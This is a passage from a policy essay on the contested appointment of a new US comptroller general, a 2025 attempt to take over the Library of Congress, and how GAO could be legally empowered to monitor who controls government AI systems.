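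The removal rules protect a bad comptroller general as well as a good one. A comptroller general who avoided awkward subjects and deferred to the White House might not meet any of the listed grounds for removal. Even if a majority in Congress thought they did, a president who wanted to keep them could veto the resolution. Impeachment wouldn't need the president's agreement, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate. The choice of comptroller general therefore matters a great deal, because Congress can do little to correct it afterwards.

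### How Congress used to choose candidates

A 1980 law created a commission to recommend candidates whenever the post is vacant. Under the U.S. Code, its ten members are the speaker of the House, the Senate's president pro tempore, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the chairs and ranking members of two oversight committees. A party that controls both chambers has six of the ten seats. The commission must recommend at least three candidates, and the president may ask for more.

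| Vacancy | What the commission did | Nominee |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Met and voted to recommend eight people | Charles Bowsher, from the list |
| 1996–98 | Interviewed candidates, then split by party and sent two lists | David Walker, who was on both lists |
| 2008–10 | Interviewed about 20 candidates, then split again | Gene Dodaro, whom both parties had supported |
| 2025–26 | Has never met | Eric Ueland |

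Much of this history comes from Krawzak (2026), *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down*. The process was never free of party politics. In 2010 Democrats sent President Obama four names, according to The Washington Times (2010). Republicans supported three of them but suspected that Democrats wanted the other, Linda Bilmes, a former Clinton appointee. In Roll Call's *List of GAO Finalists Goes to White House* (2010), Senator Susan Collins complained that the commission should have been able to agree on a list.

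Even when the commission split, it showed the president which candidates both parties could accept. Presidents Clinton and Obama chose from that group, and the Senate confirmed Walker and Dodaro unanimously. But each vacancy lasted more than two years, while an acting head ran GAO.

### The vacancy after Dodaro

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, during what Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) called a clash with the White House. The law let Dodaro name the acting head, so the president couldn't install a temporary replacement. Dodaro had chosen Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer. GAO's *Orice W. Brown Biography* (2026) says Brown will serve until the Senate confirms a successor from a list proposed by Congress.

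In January 2026, *Is the GAO the Next Battlefield* (Lawrence 2026) described the vacancy at the head of the GAO as a chance for Congress either to reassert itself or to retreat further. By September, Congress had still not acted. Roll Call's *Interest groups say president should not pick next GAO chief* (2026) reported that month that more than a dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, had urged Congress to end the president's role in the appointment.

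Democrats won both houses in the November midterms, leaving Republicans about two months of control. On the afternoon of 11 November, a public holiday, Republican staff on the Senate homeland security committee asked some Democratic offices to recommend candidates by eight o'clock the next morning. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, then announced a hearing on 19 November for "a nominee to be Comptroller General", without saying who it was. On 16 November Trump named Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy director for management.

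Paul replied to critics that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months, and that the two parties had submitted separate lists last time, in 2010. He was right about the lists, but the parties had spent about two years advertising the post and interviewing candidates then, which is hard to do overnight.

It's less clear that Trump broke the law. In *To appoint the next comptroller general of the United States* (2026), Dodaro, David Walker and the economist Steve Hanke conceded that the 1980 law doesn't expressly require the president to choose from the commission's list. According to the Senate report on the bill, the president could look elsewhere but should give the commission's recommendations "great weight". They argue that a president can't give weight to a list that doesn't exist, and that one who dislikes the candidates is supposed to ask for more. That seems the better reading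 of what Congress intended. However, the law doesn't say what happens if the commission never meets, and Trump and Paul took advantage of that gap.

### Ueland in the Senate

At the hearing, Ueland told senators, "I'm not here as a plant", and promised not to be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He said he had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). Gary Peters, the committee's ranking member, was unconvinced. He complained that when asked about enforcing the law against withholding funds, Ueland had merely repeated the president's objections to it.

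Two Republicans also had doubts. One, John Curtis of Utah, worried that Ueland was a partisan choice for a bipartisan office, but within a week he said he would vote yes because Ueland had promised to protect GAO's independence. Curtis also said he would use any oversight authority needed to make Ueland keep that promise. He would have little such authority, because breaking a promise isn't in itself grounds for removing a comptroller general.

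Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who is retiring, said on the night of the hearing that he would stop Senate leaders from including Ueland in a group vote on many nominees. Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026) quotes Tillis as saying he couldn't imagine Ueland withstanding pressure from "the people that put him there".

On 1 December the committee approved the nomination eight to seven, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote* (2026). The next day Tillis said he would keep blocking Ueland, now emphasising the process more than the man, according to Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026).

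Senate leaders then dropped Ueland from the group vote. As of 4 December the Senate hadn't confirmed him, and Tillis was refusing to let it speed up a separate vote. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026) reports that Republicans would have to use some of their remaining time in December on the nomination. If they don't, it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Maggie Hassan, the Democrat who will then chair the committee, plans to look for someone both parties can support. *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has also committed his party to a "bipartisan process".

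### For and against Ueland

Ueland knows Congress well, having been chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and later run the Republican staff of the Senate Budget Committee for four years. His work in the budget office needn't disqualify him. Nominating a top budget official has a precedent, although Krawzak says otherwise. In 1966 President Johnson chose Elmer Staats, then deputy director of OMB's predecessor, the Bureau of the Budget, and Staats served the full 15 years. But Staats had been deputy director under presidents of both parties, so senators had better evidence that he could work for either than they have for Ueland.

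There is also a respectable case for new leadership at GAO. Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress should prioritize the comptroller general nomination and reform GAO* criticizes GAO for estimating possible savings of $106 billion to $208 billion without listing all the recommendations that would produce them. It also says GAO was slow to start a pilot project, which Congress ordered in 2024, to set timeframes for carrying out new recommendations. An outsider might fix such problems sooner than someone who has spent 30 years there. Paul's argument was weaker, because he said that waste and fraud had grown under Dodaro but blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations, and a different comptroller general wouldn't necessarily change that.

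The strongest objection is that Ueland would be auditing his own work. As comptroller general he would decide whether spending decisions made while he was at OMB broke the law, and whether to sue OMB over them. He would have a similar conflict over AI, because OMB writes the government's rules for using it and compiles the inventories that GAO audits. According to his LinkedIn profile, he was performing the duties of OMB's controller in March 2026, when OMB issued its circular against deferring to GAO.

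He could withdraw from those cases. But a comptroller general also makes many choices that nobody outside GAO would notice, such as which evaluations to start without a request, whether to formally demand records from an agency, and how long to keep negotiating. A loyal former colleague could be a little more patient with the White House each time without suppressing a finding.

Ueland might damage GAO even if he turns out to be entirely independent. In an open letter, 540 former employees warned that if one party sees GAO's leadership as partisan, it can easily dismiss even the strongest evidence. This would hurt a monitor of power concentration more than most auditors, since its findings will often embarrass a president whose supporters want a reason to disbelieve them. If Ueland's GAO cleared Trump's use of AI, Democrats would distrust the result because they would see its leadership as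 partisan.

### The Library of Congress

Trump had already tried to take control of another body that serves Congress. On 8 May 2025 the White House dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, by email. Two days later it dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, part of the Library. Her office had just released a report questioning some of the ways AI companies use copyrighted works, although the timing doesn't prove the report was the reason.

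Trump then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting librarian. The Library's staff didn't accept this and kept working under Hayden's deputy, Robert Newlen. Perlmutter sued, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court allowed her to return to work while the case continued.

The Library of Congress also contains the Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions in confidence. If a Justice Department official ran the Library, the executive might find out what legislators were asking. An administration could learn from the questions alone which of its AI projects Congress had noticed.

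GAO has better legal protection than the Library. No statute limits the reasons for dismissing a librarian, whereas the comptroller general can be removed only through Congress. The Vacancies Act, which lets presidents fill many posts temporarily, excludes GAO by name. But administration officials don't accept that GAO is simply part of Congress. Vought has called it a "quasi-legislative independent entity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate and Trump on a collision course*. A president who held that view might try to dismiss the comptroller general anyway and leave the courts to decide whether the dismissal was legal. The Library's staff kept Blanche out at first by refusing to recognise him, and GAO's staff might have to do the same.

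Congress has begun to take back some of these appointments. In 2023 it removed the president from the selection of the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings. In June 2026 the House passed a bill by voice vote that would do the same for the Librarian of Congress and the head of the government's publishing office, but not for the comptroller general.

### When does a legislature want to look?

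Suppose GAO finds that an agency's AI system flags charities that criticise the president. An opposition committee chair would promptly hold a public hearing, but a chair from the president's party would have little to gain from one. It would hurt the party at the next election and might bring a challenger for the chair's own seat.

Democrats requested the DOGE audits, and the Republican majority didn't make agencies cooperate with the audits. Similarly, two senior House Democrats prompted GAO's investigation of Cheney's energy task force, and the Republican-controlled House never authorised GAO's lawsuit.

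Members of the president's party do sometimes resist. Republican senators kept GAO's budget intact in 2025, and one of them, Tillis, has held up Ueland. But Tillis isn't running again, so the White House has less to threaten him with. A monitor can't always count on support from a retiring senator with strong views.

An opposition majority has its own faults. It will want dramatic findings in time for the next election, and may lose interest in a dull annual count of the human approvals that agencies have removed. It may also exaggerate what GAO finds. And if the opposition expects to win the presidency soon, it may be reluctant to limit powers it hopes to use.

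A congressional majority from the president's own party is still the bigger problem, whichever party that is. A president has the best opportunity to concentrate power when Congress is friendly, which is also when Congress is least likely to ask for an audit. In Britain the government usually has a majority in Parliament, so the legal protections for the NAO's head are even more important there.

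### Which safeguards would help?

The most useful safeguard would be a law that requires GAO to report every year on who controls the government's most important AI systems and specifies the questions each report must answer. A later majority couldn't end the reports or soften the questions without passing another law.

Trump would have to sign such a law, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. Congress could make it easier for both parties to accept by having the duty begin in January 2029, after the next presidential election, because neither party can be sure now who will be president then. In the meantime, either house can order a GAO evaluation without the president's signature. A Democratic House could do that in January 2027, although a later House might not repeat the order.

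Congress should also write ranking members' right to request audits into the statute. Then, whichever party was in charge, someone would have both a motive to request an audit and the legal right to do so. Some members would request audits without specific grounds, hoping to find something damaging, but GAO could still decide how to carry out the requests and in what order. If GAO published every request, along with the requester's party and how it responded, outsiders could check whether it favoured one side.

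The appointment process needs changing too. Congress could let the commission choose the comptroller general itself, if a majority of each party's members agreed. That would keep out a nominee like Ueland. It would also give each party a veto, so vacancies might last even longer than two years. But a long period under an experienced acting head seems a smaller risk than 15 years under someone half of Congress distrusts.

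Removing the president from the appointment process does carry a legal risk. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that officers appointed by Congress can't bring lawsuits to enforce the law on the public's behalf. A comptroller general chosen by Congress might therefore lose the power to sue OMB for withholding funds. Lawsuits to obtain records would be easier to defend, because the Court accepted that such officers can gather information for Congress, but agencies would certainly raise the objection. A more cautious reform would let the president keep nominating the comptroller general but only from the commission's list, though the president might challenge that limit as well.

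Funding is harder to protect. The most Congress could do is fund the AI work for five years at a time, so that a hostile majority would have to pass a law to take the money back instead of leaving it out of the next annual spending bill.

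## How could the work be divided between these bodies?

GAO should probably choose the questions, demand the records and publish the findings, but borrow the people who test AI models. The executive would then not control the conclusions, and GAO would not need to build a whole laboratory. But the legal duties that Congress places on agencies matter more than how it divides the work. Laws passed in 2008 and 2020 had GAO reporting on enormous new programmes within three months, and Congress could reuse much of their wording for AI.

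### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, GAO monitors government AI alone. Its staff survey agencies, read logs, run whatever tests they can and sign the report. The main advantage is that no executive official can narrow the questions or stop publication. Dillingham and colleagues' plan for a technical team in a congressional agency is similar, though that team would concentrate on testing models. GAO has begun testing, and FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes one test in which all four chatbots produced information that GAO said could help with a terrorist attack. But finding a hidden loyalty in a model takes much more access than getting a dangerous answer out of it.

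The likeliest failure of this arrangement is that agencies refuse to cooperate, as several did in the DOGE audits.

Alternatively, Congress could give the monitoring to CAISI and have GAO check CAISI's work. CAISI may see a model before an agency buys it, and agencies have a reason to let its testers in because they want help choosing products. The most likely failure is that CAISI doesn't test for problems that would be awkward to find. For example, if it tests a model's accuracy and security but doesn't check who can change the model's instructions, GAO could find every test competent and still miss the problem. The secrecy around the White House's framework for early access would make such gaps harder to notice.

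In a joint arrangement, GAO would be responsible for the findings and borrow testers from CAISI, universities or independent laboratories. This would fit Forethought's advice to build technical capacity in both the executive and the legislature. GAO would get skills it can't easily hire, and the testers' superiors would have no say over the report. But those superiors could recall the testers just as an audit became embarrassing. Testers from CAISI might also hold back, knowing they'd return to jobs in the Commerce Department.

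GAO could reduce that risk by agreeing on the length of each loan in advance and keeping the test materials, so that a university could finish or repeat the work. For secret systems, GAO would need outsiders with security clearances, and for frontier models it would have to avoid laboratories that depend on the developer for money. These limits would leave the executive some leverage over the hardest tests.

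In Britain, the same arrangement would create a more direct conflict of interest. The AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, so the NAO could be borrowing testers from the department it was examining. The NAO would need outside laboratories from the start.

### What GAO has monitored before

GAO has carried out continuous monitoring under at least three statutory mandates.

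| | Bank rescue (2008) | Pandemic response (2020) | Weapons programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Ongoing oversight until the last asset or insurance contract is gone | Oversight of pandemic spending and the use of related powers | Assessment of selected Pentagon programmes, 2020 to 2029 |
| Interval | At least every 60 days; yearly since 2016 | Monthly briefings; a report within 90 days, then every other month for a year, then periodically | Yearly, by 30 March |
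| Access | Records, emails, property and staff; participating companies; office space in the Treasury | Records of agencies, contractors and recipients; interviews; site inspections | Pentagon data, questionnaires and interviews |

The bank rescue, known as the Troubled Asset Relief Program, became law on 3 October 2008. GAO (2008) announced on 14 October that its review was already under way. Its first 60-day report, *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2008), came out in December and called for more action on integrity, accountability and transparency. In 2009 Congress widened GAO's access rights. A monitor of AI could benefit from the same sequence, because early reports would show legislators which powers were missing while they still cared about the subject.

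The pandemic law is the closer legal precedent because, according to the U.S. Code, it required GAO to monitor "the exercise of authorities" as well as the money. A monitor of power concentration would also examine how officials exercise authority. By 21 September 2020, less than six months after the law passed, GAO (2020) had issued its third report, with 16 new recommendations.

GAO found early on that the tax authority had sent almost 1.1 million relief payments, worth nearly $1.4 billion, to dead people. It recommended that the tax authority consider ways to tell ineligible recipients how to return the money, and the agency agreed. GAO could report this quickly because it took the figures from a Treasury inspector general, who had already counted the payments. Nobody counts the human approvals that agencies replace with AI, so a monitor would take longer to report on them unless the law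 required agencies to count them.

Congress also divided oversight among two boards and two auditors in 2008, as Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act* explains. Wilhelm (2022), in *Congressional Oversight Provisions*, lists a congressional commission, a special inspector general and a committee of inspectors general that worked alongside GAO from 2020. Inspectors general received $253 million in all, while GAO got $20 million for extra staff, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). The 2020 law gave the commission, the special inspector general and the committee end dates in 2025. GAO outlasts such bodies, which is a good reason to give it the permanent part of monitoring government AI.

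Both emergency laws covered spending, which leaves payment records, and administrations accepted the oversight as part of getting trillions of dollars approved. An administration has less reason to accept monitoring of its AI, since it can often buy the software with its ordinary budget.

The weapons assessments are a better guide to what happens after the emergency. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) is the 24th edition and covers 104 programmes. Repeating the assessment lets GAO see things that a single audit would miss. Several programmes had kept their final delivery dates while postponing the steps that lead up to them, which made GAO doubt the dates. Repeated audits of government AI could reveal similar problems. For example, a department might report every year that officials review its AI's decisions while the number of reviewers falls from 60 to four.

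But annual reports can be slow. The U.S. Code sets a deadline of 30 March, but GAO published this year's edition on 2 July. The audit ran for 15 months, and most of the cost figures dated from the previous September. GAO also left out classified programmes and others with a lot of sensitive information so that it could publish the report. A similar report on AI would leave out many of the systems that matter most.

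GAO's weapons reports don't seem to have changed much at the Pentagon either. The Pentagon has agreed with many of GAO's recommendations since 2022 on how it develops weapons but hasn't fully carried them out. The average programme now takes more than 12 years to deliver. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s Slow, Costly Weapons Status Quo* compares the assessments to a yearly report card on which the grades "look stubbornly similar". Buying weapons is hard, so the Pentagon's record might be worse without the reports. Still, Congress shouldn't expect a department to give up control over a useful AI system just because an auditor raises the issue every year.

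### A department replaces a two-person approval

Suppose a department pays research grants to universities, and two career officials must sign before it can freeze a payment. On 1 March it gives the decision to an AI model. Only four political appointees can change the model's instructions. The department says it no longer has enough staff for the old procedure. That might be true. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reported a similar complaint from an IT official at the Agriculture Department.

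Suppose Congress has ordered a yearly report on government AI without changing anyone's access rights. Each September, GAO or CAISI asks every department which human approvals it has removed, and departments have two months to answer.

| | GAO alone | CAISI, checked by GAO | GAO with borrowed testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it first? | GAO | CAISI | GAO, or CAISI's testers |
| When? | By November | Possibly January, if it tests the model before purchase | By November, or January if CAISI tells GAO about the test |
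| From what record? | The survey, then user permissions and the history of the instructions | Test results, then the survey | The survey, permissions, instructions and test results |
| Who could publish? | GAO | CAISI, if its superiors allow it; GAO in a later review | GAO |
| Who could act? | Congress, or a court if a university sues | The department or the White House | Congress, a court or the department |

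If GAO worked alone and the department cooperated, the audit might take about a year, as the DOGE audits did when good logs were available. GAO would publish the following November, 20 months after the change. If the department resisted, GAO might need 18 months and still not know who had written the instructions. By then, universities that had criticised the government could have lost two years of grants.

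CAISI could be much quicker. If it tested the model in January, it might discover that the model freezes payments to any university an appointee names, regardless of the grant rules. If the appointees were acting without the president's knowledge, a warning to the White House could restore the two signatures within a week. If the White House wanted the change, the warning would probably go no further. GAO would read the test results in its next review, but they wouldn't show that the department had removed the two officials or that only appointees could instruct the model. GAO would have to ask the department about both.

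Under the joint arrangement, GAO could require CAISI to send it a list of every model CAISI tests for an agency. GAO could then start asking questions in January and publish about ten months after the change. The borrowed testers would run old cases through a copy of the model, changing only whether the university had sued the government, to see if that affected the decision.

GAO wouldn't need those tests to report the main problem, though. An ordinary auditor could compare the old procedure with the list of permissions and see that two career officials had lost their veto and four appointees had gained control. GAO should publish that immediately and add the test results later. Otherwise the department could delay the whole report by arguing about access to the model.

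### What Congress has proposed so far

GAO already works on AI, mostly when legislators ask. Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026) reports that two Republican chairmen asked for a review of state and federal AI laws. GAO has also acted without a request, using the comptroller general's authority to review the AI rules that federal agencies must follow.

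Recent bills would give GAO narrower duties. *H.R. 4974* (2025), as published on Congress.wiki, would require one GAO report, within 180 days, on whether AI could help the tax authority detect fraud. The CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill on children's use of chatbots, would have GAO evaluate how well that law worked, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Neither bill would have GAO examine who controls the government's AI systems.

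Other bills address related problems. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, which would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. The audits could help find hidden loyalties, but they would not examine the companies' government customers. The American Leadership in AI Act does cover government use, but it comes quite close to having the executive monitor itself. According to American Action Forum's summary, each major agency would appoint a chief AI officer to evaluate its systems, and OMB and the agency heads would enforce the rules. The bill would also authorise $10 million for CAISI in 2027.

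In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that legislators were also proposing safeguards for federal AI agents. A bill like that might be a convenient place to add a monitoring duty. But the new Democratic majority will face competing demands. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that one technology coalition hopes for more attention to consumer protection.

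### What a monitoring statute would need

The statute should give GAO a standing duty to report on any AI system that makes or shapes serious decisions, such as prosecutions, deportations, grant freezes and military strikes. The duty should last as long as the system is in use, just as GAO's oversight of the bank rescue lasted as long as that programme did. A fixed end date would let a majority that dislikes the mandate end it by doing nothing, which could happen to the weapons mandate that Congress will have to renew after 2029.

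Departments would need to create the evidence as they go along. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues about a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, that without records made at the time and independent verification, oversight begins too late. For each important system the law should require a department to keep:

- every version of the instructions, with the name of the person who changed them and of anyone who asked for the change
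- a dated list of everyone who could use or instruct the system
- the requests people made and the system's answers
- a notice of any human approval the department removed, sent to GAO within 30 days

GAO should receive a copy of the first two records every month, so that nobody can quietly edit them later. The requests and answers need more care, because a president could use a searchable file of everything officials have typed to look for disloyal staff. Departments could encrypt the file, allow access only for a stated audit, and record each search.

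Congress should state in law that GAO and its contractors may test a working copy of an AI model. The bank rescue law, as reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Oversight and Audits*, gave GAO access to "papers, things, or property" that the programme owned or used. A model fits that description more easily than it fits the word "records" in GAO's general access law, but lawyers could still argue for years about whether "things" includes models.

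The same bank rescue law required the Treasury to put a GAO access clause in every agreement with a participating company. An AI statute could require a similar clause in every government AI contract and subcontract, specifically covering logs, the developer's instructions and audit reports. GAO couldn't publish the participating companies' trade secrets but could show them to congressional committees. The same rule would be a sensible compromise for model weights. A statutory clause would also take precedence over President Trump's November order on contractors, although the White House could still claim that the Constitution protects some messages.

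None of this guarantees that a department would obey. The pandemic law left GAO with its ordinary enforcement procedure, so it was still unclear whether a court would hear its lawsuit. Congress could also ban departments from spending money on any system whose records they have withheld from GAO for more than 60 days. Finance staff might then insist on compliance, because they can be personally penalized for spending money in breach of such a ban. A White House prepared to ignore spending laws could ignore this one, but it would have to do so openly.

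The bank rescue law made the Treasury reimburse GAO for the full cost of its oversight. That protects a monitor better than a single grant like the $20 million in 2020, because GAO wouldn't have to compete for the money each year. But a department could reimburse GAO late, so Congress should let GAO draw the money from a central fund. Ranking members should have the same right as chairs to request extra audits, for the reasons given in the discussion of partisanship.

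The weapons reports suggest that a deadline alone isn't enough. On the due date, GAO should have to publish what it has established and name each department that hasn't answered. The department should then have to respond. PolicyRisk notes that the bank rescue law required the programme to fix problems that auditors found or certify to Congress that no action was necessary. Under a similar rule, the secretary in the grants case would have to restore the second signature or sign a statement that four political appointees should control the payments alone. That statement would be useful evidence at a hearing.

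Congress needs a confidential way to oversee secret systems. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports that in October the ranking members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing, after questioning President Trump's use of AI to inform military operations. They wanted to discuss subjects including document retention policies and vendor contracts. A statute could replace such requests with a classified annual report that goes to the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees on the same day. GAO can't easily get intelligence records itself, but another provision of the 2008 law, reproduced by PolicyRisk, required the Treasury to share the information it used with congressional support agencies so that they could help committees with oversight. A similar clause could let GAO analysts with clearances read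 the logs for the intelligence committees. The public report should at least give the number of secret systems examined and the number of refusals, so that voters can tell whether anyone is examining these systems.

With these provisions, the department in the grants case would have to notify GAO of the lost signatures by 31 March. GAO would already have the list of permissions and the instructions. If the law gave it 60 days to report, as the bank rescue law did, it would publish by 30 May, three months after the change instead of 20 months. The appointees could still try to conceal the change by not notifying GAO, but the monthly records would show four new names and two missing ones, so GAO would know which department to contact.
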